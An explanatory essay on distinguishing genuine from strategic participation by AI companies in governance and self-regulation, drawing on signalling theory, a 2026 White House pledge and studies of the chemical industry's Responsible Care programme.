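# How to tell genuine from strategic participation by AI companies in multistakeholder governance

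## Multistakeholder governance and the two kinds of participation

Multistakeholder governance is rule-making in which companies, governments, civil society groups and outside experts take part together. Governments have relied on it for the internet, online privacy and, more recently, artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models help to write the rules for them. When two companies sign the same pledge, one may change its conduct as a result, while the other may sign to improve its reputation and in the hope of avoiding legislation. An official who must decide how far to rely on each company cannot tell them apart by their signatures.

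On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Hürriyet Daily News noted in *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

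On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill with enforceable technical standards, under which a new AI Safety Board would see models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) also describes House Speaker Mike Johnson praising the industry's "statement of principles" without committing to any legislation. That fits the suspicion that the pledge gave Congress a reason to wait. But the signatories also accepted a sentence saying that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Cruz had other objections to Warner's bill, including the power it would give the new board, so the day's events don't show what each company intended.

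### Between self-regulation and legislation

Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance* quotes the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which defines such governance as a process in which affected parties can take part in the decision if they want to, but "no single interest can unilaterally capture control". Many bodies that call themselves multistakeholder do not meet this definition. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, objected that the label is too crude because organisers have applied it to processes that are not particularly open. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, called the whole institution "inchoate". An observer can therefore learn little from a company's seat on such a body without knowing who else has a seat and who makes the decisions.

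Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Its board balances industry with public-benefit organisations, but *Regulating Reality* (2025) reports frustration with the Partnership's closeness to industry and treats that tension as typical of multistakeholder bodies.

Pure self-regulation leaves the other parties out. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) defines it as companies voluntarily adopting guidelines, principles and oversight mechanisms without a direct legal mandate. In legislation, elected representatives decide under fixed voting rules, and a company can only try to persuade them. Co-regulation lies between the two. Government and private parties share the work; for example, a legislature might set the goal and let industry write the standard. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long operated a limited version of this.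 It cannot make a company join a privacy code, but it can act against one that publicly joins and then breaks the code.

### The case for it and the case against

In *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) explain that governments hope to draw on industry experts' knowledge of what is workable, move faster than a legislature, and make companies readier to follow rules they helped to write. The argument from expertise is stronger for AI than for privacy. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, while companies hold much of the knowledge that would help lawmakers choose.

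Critics of privacy self-regulation answered that industry used it to avert or delay law, that the resulting codes were lax and served public relations, and that companies had a poor record of following them. Tene and Hughes tested the official hopes against the Do Not Track talks. Do Not Track was a signal that let a web browser tell sites its user did not want to be tracked. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium, a technical standards body, formed a working group of advertisers, browser makers, privacy advocates and others to turn the signal into a standard. After more than two years, the group had not agreed on what "tracking" meant.

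Tene and Hughes acknowledge that one failure proves little about the method, and billions of dollars depended on the subject they chose. But their other examples aren't encouraging either. A US government agency led talks that produced a code on privacy notices in mobile apps, but it was unclear which companies, if any, would adopt it. European data protection law had invited industries to submit codes of conduct for approval since 1995, but in nearly twenty years only one code arrived. Outside technology, the record is more mixed. The Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism*, a critical account, concedes that the Forest Stewardship Council transformed a significant part of the world timber market, even as it struggled to sustain its own governance.

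Governments also have self-interested reasons to convene these talks. Jonathan Mayer, a researcher who took part in the Do Not Track talks, told Tene and Hughes that officials like to call for a dialogue because it is easy: "You don't have to take a position on the issue". A government hosting talks may therefore not mind if a company delays them.

### Motive and effect

Nobody outside a company can see why it joined, and people inside may give different answers. Workable definitions have to start from effects.

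- **Genuine participation** is taking part in ways that make rules or conduct safer than they would otherwise have been.
- **Strategic participation** is taking part in order to delay, weaken or forestall rules while gaining credit for cooperating.

The words "in order to" keep purpose in the second definition, and an observer has to infer that purpose from the repeated effects of a company's participation. For example, late comments on a draft before every deadline are probably deliberate, though a single late comment may be an accident.

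A company's participation should be judged against what would have happened without it, rather than against an ideal rule. Suppose a drafting group is considering a duty to show inspectors each new model 45 days before release, and a company persuades the group to shorten this to 20 days. If the group had the votes for 45 days, the company weakened the rule. If the 45-day version was going to fail, and the 20-day version passed with the company's backing, the company made the rules safer, even though it argued for the shorter period throughout. Conversely, a company can add strong clauses to a voluntary code and still leave the public less safe if the code takes the place of a law with penalties.

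Good intentions do not guarantee a good effect. Microsoft had proposed a Do Not Track standard to the consortium, and in 2012 it announced that its browser would send the signal by default. This appeared to favour privacy, but Tene and Hughes think it may have doomed talks that were already stagnant.

Researchers can observe neither a company's motive nor what would otherwise have happened, but they can estimate the second by comparing members of a programme with similar companies that stayed out, or one draft of a text with the next. They have no similar way to estimate motive, which still matters for predicting what a company will do. A company that hired auditors because it wants safe models will probably keep them when they become expensive, whereas one that hired them to reduce pressure from Congress may let them go once that pressure fades. Past effects alone may not distinguish these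 two companies. To tell them apart, an observer needs to see an act that is worthwhile for genuine participants but not for strategic ones.

### Companies that fit neither description

A company may back a real safety rule out of self-interest, for example because the rule burdens its rivals. By the test of effects, such support counts as genuine participation if the rule makes conduct safer, however little the company cares about safety.

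The suspicion behind the term is old. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's thesis that an industry usually gains control of its own regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. Capture is more likely when innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and regulators know less than the companies, and all of these are true of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not be corrupt, and that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers against competitors. That history and the design of some laws count somewhat against the popular theory that AI companies ask for regulation to shut out small rivals. For example, New York's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, targets developers with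 more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), so its heaviest duties don't apply to the start-ups that such a strategy would need to burden.

Self-interested support is useful while it lasts, but it depends on the company gaining an advantage. A company may defend the clauses that burden its competitors more than itself and fight the ones that burden it most.

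People within a company can also disagree about what it should seek from government. In September 2026 LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a report that three senators were drafting a bipartisan AI safety bill largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive signed the White House accord and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". People who had worked at Anthropic would give different accounts of what the company wanted from Washington that month.

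A company's purpose in participating can also change over time. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves or maximise the value of their shares. The question was rhetorical and he was arguing for his bill, but new owners could plausibly change a company's priorities even if its founders' earlier promises were sincere. A judgement about participation is therefore safer when it covers one company's conduct on one rule over a stated period.

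### Opposing a bad rule and obstructing a good one

Opposition is weak evidence of bad faith. Some proposed rules would do little for safety at great cost, and a company that helps to defeat one may leave the public no worse off. A company can also have principled grounds for resisting a whole category of rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that lawmakers should start by mandating transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. A company that shares this view could oppose a bill that prescribes particular tests and support one that requires it to publish its own tests, without contradicting itself.

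A company's response to the second bill is the better evidence of whether its opposition is honest. An honest opponent can usually name a version it would accept and supports that version when drafters produce it, while an obstructive one raises a new objection each time drafters address the last.

Public accounts of lobbying seldom give enough detail to apply this distinction. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* credits the RAISE Act's sponsors with overcoming lobbyists and venture capitalists who spent millions trying to defeat or weaken the bill. That is the winning side's account, and the amount spent does not show whether the objections had merit.

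The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps providers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many different tasks) comply with its AI Act. Dataconomy reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the code, while Meta publicly refused in protest at the legislation. Meta's open refusal earned it no credit for cooperating, so it falls outside the definition of strategic participation. Open refusal is also easier to detect than signing and then doing nothing.

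### How voluntary programmes go wrong

Adverse selection is a programme's tendency to attract poor performers because they gain the most from its good name. A chemical maker with a history of leaks, for example, gains more from a safety logo than one with a clean record. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a standard case of this problem being studied. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Canadian producers started the programme in 1985 and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988. Researchers have since compared the emissions of members and non-members.

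A company can also join a programme without changing the conduct the programme covers, which is called symbolic participation. An AI developer would be doing this if it published a policy on dangerous capabilities and then released its next model on the same schedule and with the same tests as before.

The possibility is a particular concern with two sets of promises by AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their systems from theft. Eight more companies joined that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangers a company tests for and the safeguards it will apply. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) includes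 a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its makers cannot keep the risks below thresholds set in advance.

Forestalling regulation means using voluntary action to make a binding law less likely or weaker. In July 1999 the FTC told Congress that a law on online privacy was inappropriate because industry was trying to regulate itself. A year later most of its commissioners asked for legislation, but in 2014, when Tene and Hughes were writing, the United States was still debating a comprehensive privacy law. The episode shows how forestalling can work, but it doesn't prove that anyone planned it, because Congress can fail to pass a law for many other reasons.

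### What is binding in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and can demand documents, examine models and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so companies are still negotiating but now face possible penalties.

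The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but three states have filled part of the gap with frontier AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) compares them. These laws may be vulnerable. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Trump had signed an order in December 2025 aiming to override state AI laws, an approach known as federal preemption. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports the penalties under New York's law.

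| Rule or promise | Status | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor) |
| EU AI Act: main rules for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Nothing until then |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Helps a company to comply with the Act |
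| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | State bodies can check companies' claims |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (EconoTimes) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 2027 | Includes independent audits (Morrison Foerster) |
| White House 2023, Seoul 2024, White House 2026 | Voluntary | Reputation |

Legal requirements and voluntary promises overlap more than the table shows. California lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, an approach that Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify". In New York, a large developer still chooses much of what its framework promises, but it will face penalties for materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows that framework. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*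 (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A cautious company may respond by promising less, whatever its intentions.

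## When a firm's behaviour can reveal its purpose

Economists studying job applicants first worked out when an act can reveal a hidden quality. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, and applicants of all abilities will claim to be good. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that an employer can learn from a qualification only if it is easier for able people to obtain. Otherwise, able and less able people make the same choice about whether to get it, so the employer cannot use it to tell them apart.

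In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, so a worker who reaches that level earns 1 more. If reaching it costs a less able worker 1.4 and an able worker 0.7, only able workers will study, which confirms the employer's belief about who studies. Spence assumed that the education taught nothing useful, so the employer could rely on it only because it cost able workers less.

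### The separating condition

For an AI company, let B be the gain from being believed, such as friendlier officials or a weaker law. Let c_G be the cost of some act to a genuine participant and c_S its cost to a strategic one. The act separates them if

c_G < B < c_S

The same act can require a genuine participant to give up less than a strategic one, because the two want different things. If companies let an outside assessor block the release of dangerous models, a genuine participant gives up little because it would have held back most such models anyway. A strategic one loses sales it had planned to make.

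| Gain (B) | Cost to a genuine participant | Cost to a strategic one | Who performs the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 15 | Genuine only |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| 20 | 4 | 15 | Both |
| 10 | 12 | 15 | Neither |

If an act brings a gain of 10 and costs a genuine participant 4 and a strategic one 15, the genuine participant comes out 6 ahead by acting, while the strategic one would lose 5. If the costs are only 1 and 2, both act, so the act no longer distinguishes them, which is called pooling. Raising the gain to 20 with the original costs also causes pooling, because the strategic participant now comes out 5 ahead by acting. Officials who increase the reward for an act can therefore make it useless as evidence of genuine participation.

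Lobbying can have the same result by lowering the cost of an act. In June 2026 a US executive order asked AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the period was apparently 90 days before lobbying shortened it. If 90 days would have cost the two kinds of company 4 and 15, and the cost is proportional to the length of testing, 30 days would cost them about 1.3 and 5, so both would volunteer for a gain of 10. The shorter period might still be better for safety if it brought in companies that would have refused the longer one, but an official could infer less from who took part.

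Pooling can also last. Spence described qualifications that every applicant obtains only because employers assume the worst of anyone without one. A pledge that all the leading AI companies have signed may work the same way, since a company that would rather not sign may sign anyway to avoid standing out.

He also pointed out that a difference in cost is not enough if there are too few acts to choose from. In his example, if workers could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit would be too little to deter the less able and three would be too much to be worthwhile for the able. An AI company that could choose only between signing a pledge and halting development would face much the same problem, however good its intentions.

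### How far one act should change a belief

In practice, some genuine participants will skip an act that suits most of them, and some strategic ones will perform it because an executive insisted. An observer can allow for these exceptions by using the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which genuine participants perform the act divided by the rate at which strategic ones do. After seeing a company perform the act, the observer multiplies the prior odds that the company is genuine by this ratio.

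Take a company that an observer thinks is equally likely to be genuine or strategic. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Act | Genuine participants who perform it | Strategic ones who perform it | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the company acts | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 33% |
| Letting an assessor block a release | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% | 39% |

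The rare act raises belief to 89%, but its absence lowers belief only to about 39%, because most genuine participants don't perform it either. Most companies of both kinds publish a policy, and failing to do so is slightly worse evidence about a company. The result also depends on the observer's initial belief, so someone who began at 20% would reach 67% after the rare act.

Multiplying ratios can overstate the evidence when several acts have a common cause. Suppose a company signs a pledge, publishes a policy, joins a forum, sends its chief executive to a summit and funds a research prize, and each act has a ratio of 1.33. If the acts were independent, they would raise belief from 50% to 81%. But if the company's public relations department planned all five as one campaign, and any company that did one would do the rest, belief should rise only to 57%, the same as after a single act.

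The likelihood ratio for a second act should compare only companies that have already performed the first. If 90% of genuine signatories and 85% of strategic signatories go on to publish a policy, publication raises the probability that a signatory is genuine from 57% to about 59%. A long list of good deeds may therefore provide little more evidence of genuine participation than the first deed alone.

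Observers can't calculate such percentages, because nobody has a list of AI companies and their true purposes, and there are few leading developers to count. In practice, they have to estimate the ratio by judgement. It is mainly useful as a reminder to ask how many strategic companies would have done the same thing.

### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does the speaker no direct harm. Such a statement can still be believable. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant whom an employer could give either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be unhappy in a job that didn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie about it. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim to be able either way, so the employer can learn nothing from her claim. A company's declared commitment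 to safety resembles the second case, because the company would like officials to believe it whether or not it is true.

Much of what companies tell drafters concerns technical facts, where their interests partly match the public's. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who knows more than the listener and has somewhat different aims. They proved that the speaker can convey only the range in which the truth lies, and that talk is more informative when their preferences are more alike.

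Suppose a safety test takes 20 days, but a company wants the regulator to believe it takes 30, to give itself some slack. The regulator can't trust an exact figure because it expects the company to inflate any figure it gives. It might still believe "weeks rather than months", since a company that exaggerated the time to months could end up with a waiting period of months. A drafting group can use such rough information even from a company it distrusts.

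Farrell and Gibbons, in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, found that a second listener can make a speaker more honest with the first, or less. If its investors are listening, a company may be less willing to tell a regulator that a rule would ruin it. But a company that would admit a fault in its model to a regulator in private may not mention it in front of customers. Opening a meeting to the public therefore does not guarantee that companies will speak more frankly.

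Farrell and Rabin write that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. It is doubtful how far this applies to statements that a company's lawyers have approved.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) describes four kinds of loss a government can accept to make its word believable. They differ in whether the government takes the loss now or later, and in whether the amount depends on what it does afterwards. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

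| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of its later conduct on the cost | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | It can recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

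CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, because a company that has built a testing laboratory has spent the money whether or not it tests anything. What a company would lose by breaking its word is usually better evidence of what it will do than what it has already spent.

Quek ran a series of experiments to test how credible people found each kind of signal. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible than a free one only when the cost was high. Reducible costs made it more credible even when they were low. The experiments concerned conflict between states, and they measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to believe it.

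There is also a theoretical objection to relying on sunk and installment costs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that an aggressive state would gain more from being trusted than a restrained state would, because trust would give it time to acquire the means of domination. The aggressive state would therefore accept any fixed cost that a restrained state would accept.

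The same may be true of some companies. A developer that already does what a proposed law would require gains little by avoiding the law, whereas one that would have to change its business gains a lot. In the earlier example, both kinds of company gained 10 if officials trusted them. If a strategic company gained 20 instead, it would perform the act despite losing 15 by it, and officials could no longer use the act to tell the two kinds apart.

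Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that depend on later conduct, such as assets that a state places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its commitment. But the sum must grow with the temptation to break the commitment, and they doubt that even large sums would be enough when a state could gain dominance over other countries. A company's temptations are smaller, but a deposit that was large when its models earned little could become trivial as its revenue grew.

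Imbrie, Daniels and Toner cited Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as an example of an installment cost. Anthropic waited until another company had put out a similarly capable product, which they took as a sign that it wanted to avoid a hurried race. A company can lose sales and attention by delaying a release, but an outsider could not tell how much Anthropic lost, since a company loses much less if its product is not ready to sell. A young company might also have gained recruits and investors from a reputation for caution. The delay is some evidence of genuine purpose, though weaker than the lost sales alone would suggest.

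### Voluntary action that replaces a law

For many companies, the largest reward for seeming responsible is avoiding a new law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In the model, people campaign for a law only if the improvements it would bring outweigh the cost of organising and lobbying for it. Companies can therefore prevent the campaign by making some of those improvements themselves.

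Suppose a law would give the public safety worth 10 and the campaign for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing voluntarily, people campaign, win and end up 6 ahead. But suppose the companies voluntarily provide safety worth 7. A law would then add only 3, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid the most demanding part of the law, and the public ends up 7 ahead instead of 6.

This is strategic participation if judged by its effect on conduct, because companies behave less safely than the law would have required. But their conduct does improve, and the public gains overall once the cost of the campaign it avoided is counted. A real change in a company's conduct therefore doesn't rule out a strategic purpose.

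The public gains only if it knows what it is getting. If the companies promise safety worth 7 and deliver 2, people who trusted the promise end up with 2 instead of 6. Checking whether companies keep their promises therefore matters more than finding out why they made them.

The evidence for the model comes from releases of toxic chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when that threat rose. The measure is imperfect, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution. Even so, the model gives a reason to watch whether AI companies' voluntary efforts shrink when a bill fails.

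*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, it found that relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. Answers in an experiment may overstate the effect on an actual bill, but it is striking that officials were also dissuaded.

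The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, so a strategic company has a reason to want its rivals to sign the same pledge. Once they all have, nobody can tell from the signatures which companies are genuine.

### Rich companies, interested supporters and imitators

The separating condition holds only if an act costs strategic companies more than genuine ones. The cost of paperwork may depend more on a company's wealth than on its motives. Suppose a detailed safety policy costs a small genuine developer 12, because its few engineers must stop work to write it, and costs a large strategic company 2. If the gain is 10, only the strategic company will write one. An official who treated the policy as a sign of good faith would misjudge both companies.

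Wealth gives a company less of an advantage when the cost of an act grows with the size of its business. Delaying a product by a month, for example, costs a large seller more than a small one. Even then, the delay reveals a company's purpose only if genuine participants mind it less than strategic ones, perhaps because they would have used the month for testing anyway.

A different error is to mistake a self-interested supporter for a genuine one. Suppose a safety rule would cost a company 15 but also burden its rivals, which is worth 8 to the company. The net cost is 7, so a gain of 10 is enough for the company to back the rule, as a genuine participant would. An official who mistook the company for a genuine participant would expect its support to last. But if the rivals adapt and the advantage shrinks to 2, the net cost rises to 13 and the company has reason to change sides. A company's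 promise carries a similar risk if it is conditional on its rivals' conduct.

An observer can partly guard against this by looking for cases where a company supports a rule that gives it no competitive advantage. Such cases may be rare, because most rules affect some companies more than others.

Imitation is the most persistent of the three problems, because it gets worse as officials get better at reading signals. Once companies know which acts impress officials, the strategic ones have a reason to find the easiest version of each. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard a signal is to send without taking the action it is supposed to represent. For example, a company can announce a safety team without giving it any power over releases, and a poor performer can join a respected programme to hide behind the other members.

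Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Their letters became better tailored to the jobs, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers immediately fell by 52%. The fall was larger among experienced employers. As *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains, signals such as cover letters are credible only to the extent that they take different amounts of knowledge and effort to produce, and generative AI makes them much easier to produce. Safety policies and comments on draft rules are also written documents, so officials should probably expect them to lose value as signals too.

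Officials are worse placed than employers to notice a misleading signal. In Spence's account, an employer sees how well new workers perform, revises its beliefs and adjusts the wages it offers the next applicants. A regulator may wait years to discover that a company's cooperation was insincere, and by then the company may have obtained the weaker law it wanted.

The employers on the labour platform responded by paying more attention to workers' past jobs. Spence would have called these an index, a characteristic that a person cannot alter, rather than a signal, which a person can. A company can misreport its record, but it cannot change what it did. It can improve the record only by behaving well from now on, and if it does so strategically to win trust, the public benefits from the better conduct in the meantime.

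Standard models of signalling assume that the sender's character stays fixed, so a good record is a less reliable guide after a change of leadership or incentives. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They were writing about governments, but a company's board can change faster than a government, and without the public notice that an election gives.

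## Joining a voluntary programme: evidence from chemical makers and power companies

Joining a programme is often the first cooperative act by a company that outsiders can see. Its later behaviour is usually harder to observe, but US chemical plants have to report their toxic releases to the government, and power companies report their fuel and emissions. Researchers have used these reports to compare members of two voluntary programmes with non-members.

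### How Responsible Care worked

By the late 1980s American chemical companies shared a bad reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls showing that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Accidents at careless companies, above all the gas leak at Bhopal, therefore hurt the reputation of careful ones, which could do little about it alone.

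The members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US chemical trade association, ratified Responsible Care in October 1989. The association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. It made the programme a condition of membership, so a company could refuse only by leaving the association, which also defended it against government regulation. Many companies had belonged for years and hardly made a separate decision to take part in Responsible Care, so their participation is weak evidence of what they wanted.

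The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and the use of products after sale. They prescribed procedures to run and specialists to employ, but set no limits on emissions. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. AI companies have similar freedom under their safety frameworks.

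Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's stated policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote, about ten years after the programme began. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

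The nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had got around this difficulty with the support of a federal regulator, which Responsible Care lacked. The Institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the regulator, which could then inspect the plant. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Supporters thought the programme could work without penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where chief executives of lagging companies might be embarrassed in front of others and engineers could learn cheaper ways to reduce waste. If the supporters were right, members should have improved faster than other companies, with the dirtiest members improving most. Sceptics expected poor performers to join to improve their reputations and then do little.

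### Comparing members with other companies

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using reports from 1987 to 1996. Large plants emit more than small ones, and some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so total emissions would have been a poor measure. They accounted for these differences in three steps.

First, they weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers a legal duty to report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated, for each sector and year, how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. Finally, they subtracted this from what the plant had reported:

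relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than expected for its size and sector. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

Companies with higher scores for relative emissions were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were companies in dirtier sectors. This pattern is consistent with adverse selection. But members were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals, which suggests that some belonged because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The correlation between membership and relative emissions was also only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so an official could have learned very little about a company's pollution from its membership alone.

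Even that small difference may not be entirely real. King and Lenox note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did. Members may also have needed fewer workers to make the same amount of product, in which case the method would have underestimated their output and made them look dirtier for their size than they were.

The results on improvement are harder to interpret. The table gives the estimated effect of membership on a company's or plant's yearly improvement between 1990 and 1996, in units of the relative emissions score. A negative number means members improved more slowly than non-members. The standard error measures each estimate's uncertainty, and an estimate smaller in size than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

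| Comparison | Effect of membership | Standard error | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, members against others | −0.045 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Companies, each against its own record | −0.070 | 0.040 | No |
| Plants, members against others | −0.021 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Plants, each against its own record | −0.009 | 0.021 | No |

The fixed-effects method compares each company with its own record over time, which removes any lasting difference between members and other companies, such as unusually old equipment. But it can detect an effect of membership only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Under this method, the estimate for companies grew, and it lost statistical significance only because the uncertainty nearly tripled. The estimate for plants shrank almost to zero.

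King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members down, but more confident that it had not sped them up. That seems right, although the last row of the table is consistent with a small benefit.

They also found that the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. One possible explanation is that Responsible Care drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the companies outside it. If so, the programme reduced pollution among companies that never joined, and comparing members with non-members would wrongly treat that reduction as evidence against the programme.

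### Correcting for who chooses to join

A company that expects trouble in reducing its pollution may join a programme to get help or to deflect criticism. Its emissions would fall slowly whether or not the programme worked. A company that was about to install cleaner equipment anyway might join to get credit for it. King and Lenox could only partly account for these reasons for joining.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the reasons for joining it. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used instruments, which are facts that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

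An earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If many such plants go on to pollute less than similar plants owned by non-members, the programme probably caused the difference.

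The method would fail if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to its plant in Louisiana, because the New Jersey rules would then affect the Louisiana plant directly. The researchers tested for this problem statistically. They also used a second set of instruments that works for companies with only one plant, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

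The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. A company might make less effort to cut pollution if membership protected it from criticism that would otherwise have forced it to improve.

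The size of the effect is less certain than the figure suggests. The earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, found no difference between members and others in most of its tests, and an increase of 7–9% in air pollution in several. It also reports that, before any statistical correction, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants in the 1990s and by only 2.6% at others. The finding that membership made pollution worse therefore depends heavily on the correction. One could reasonably doubt that finding, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

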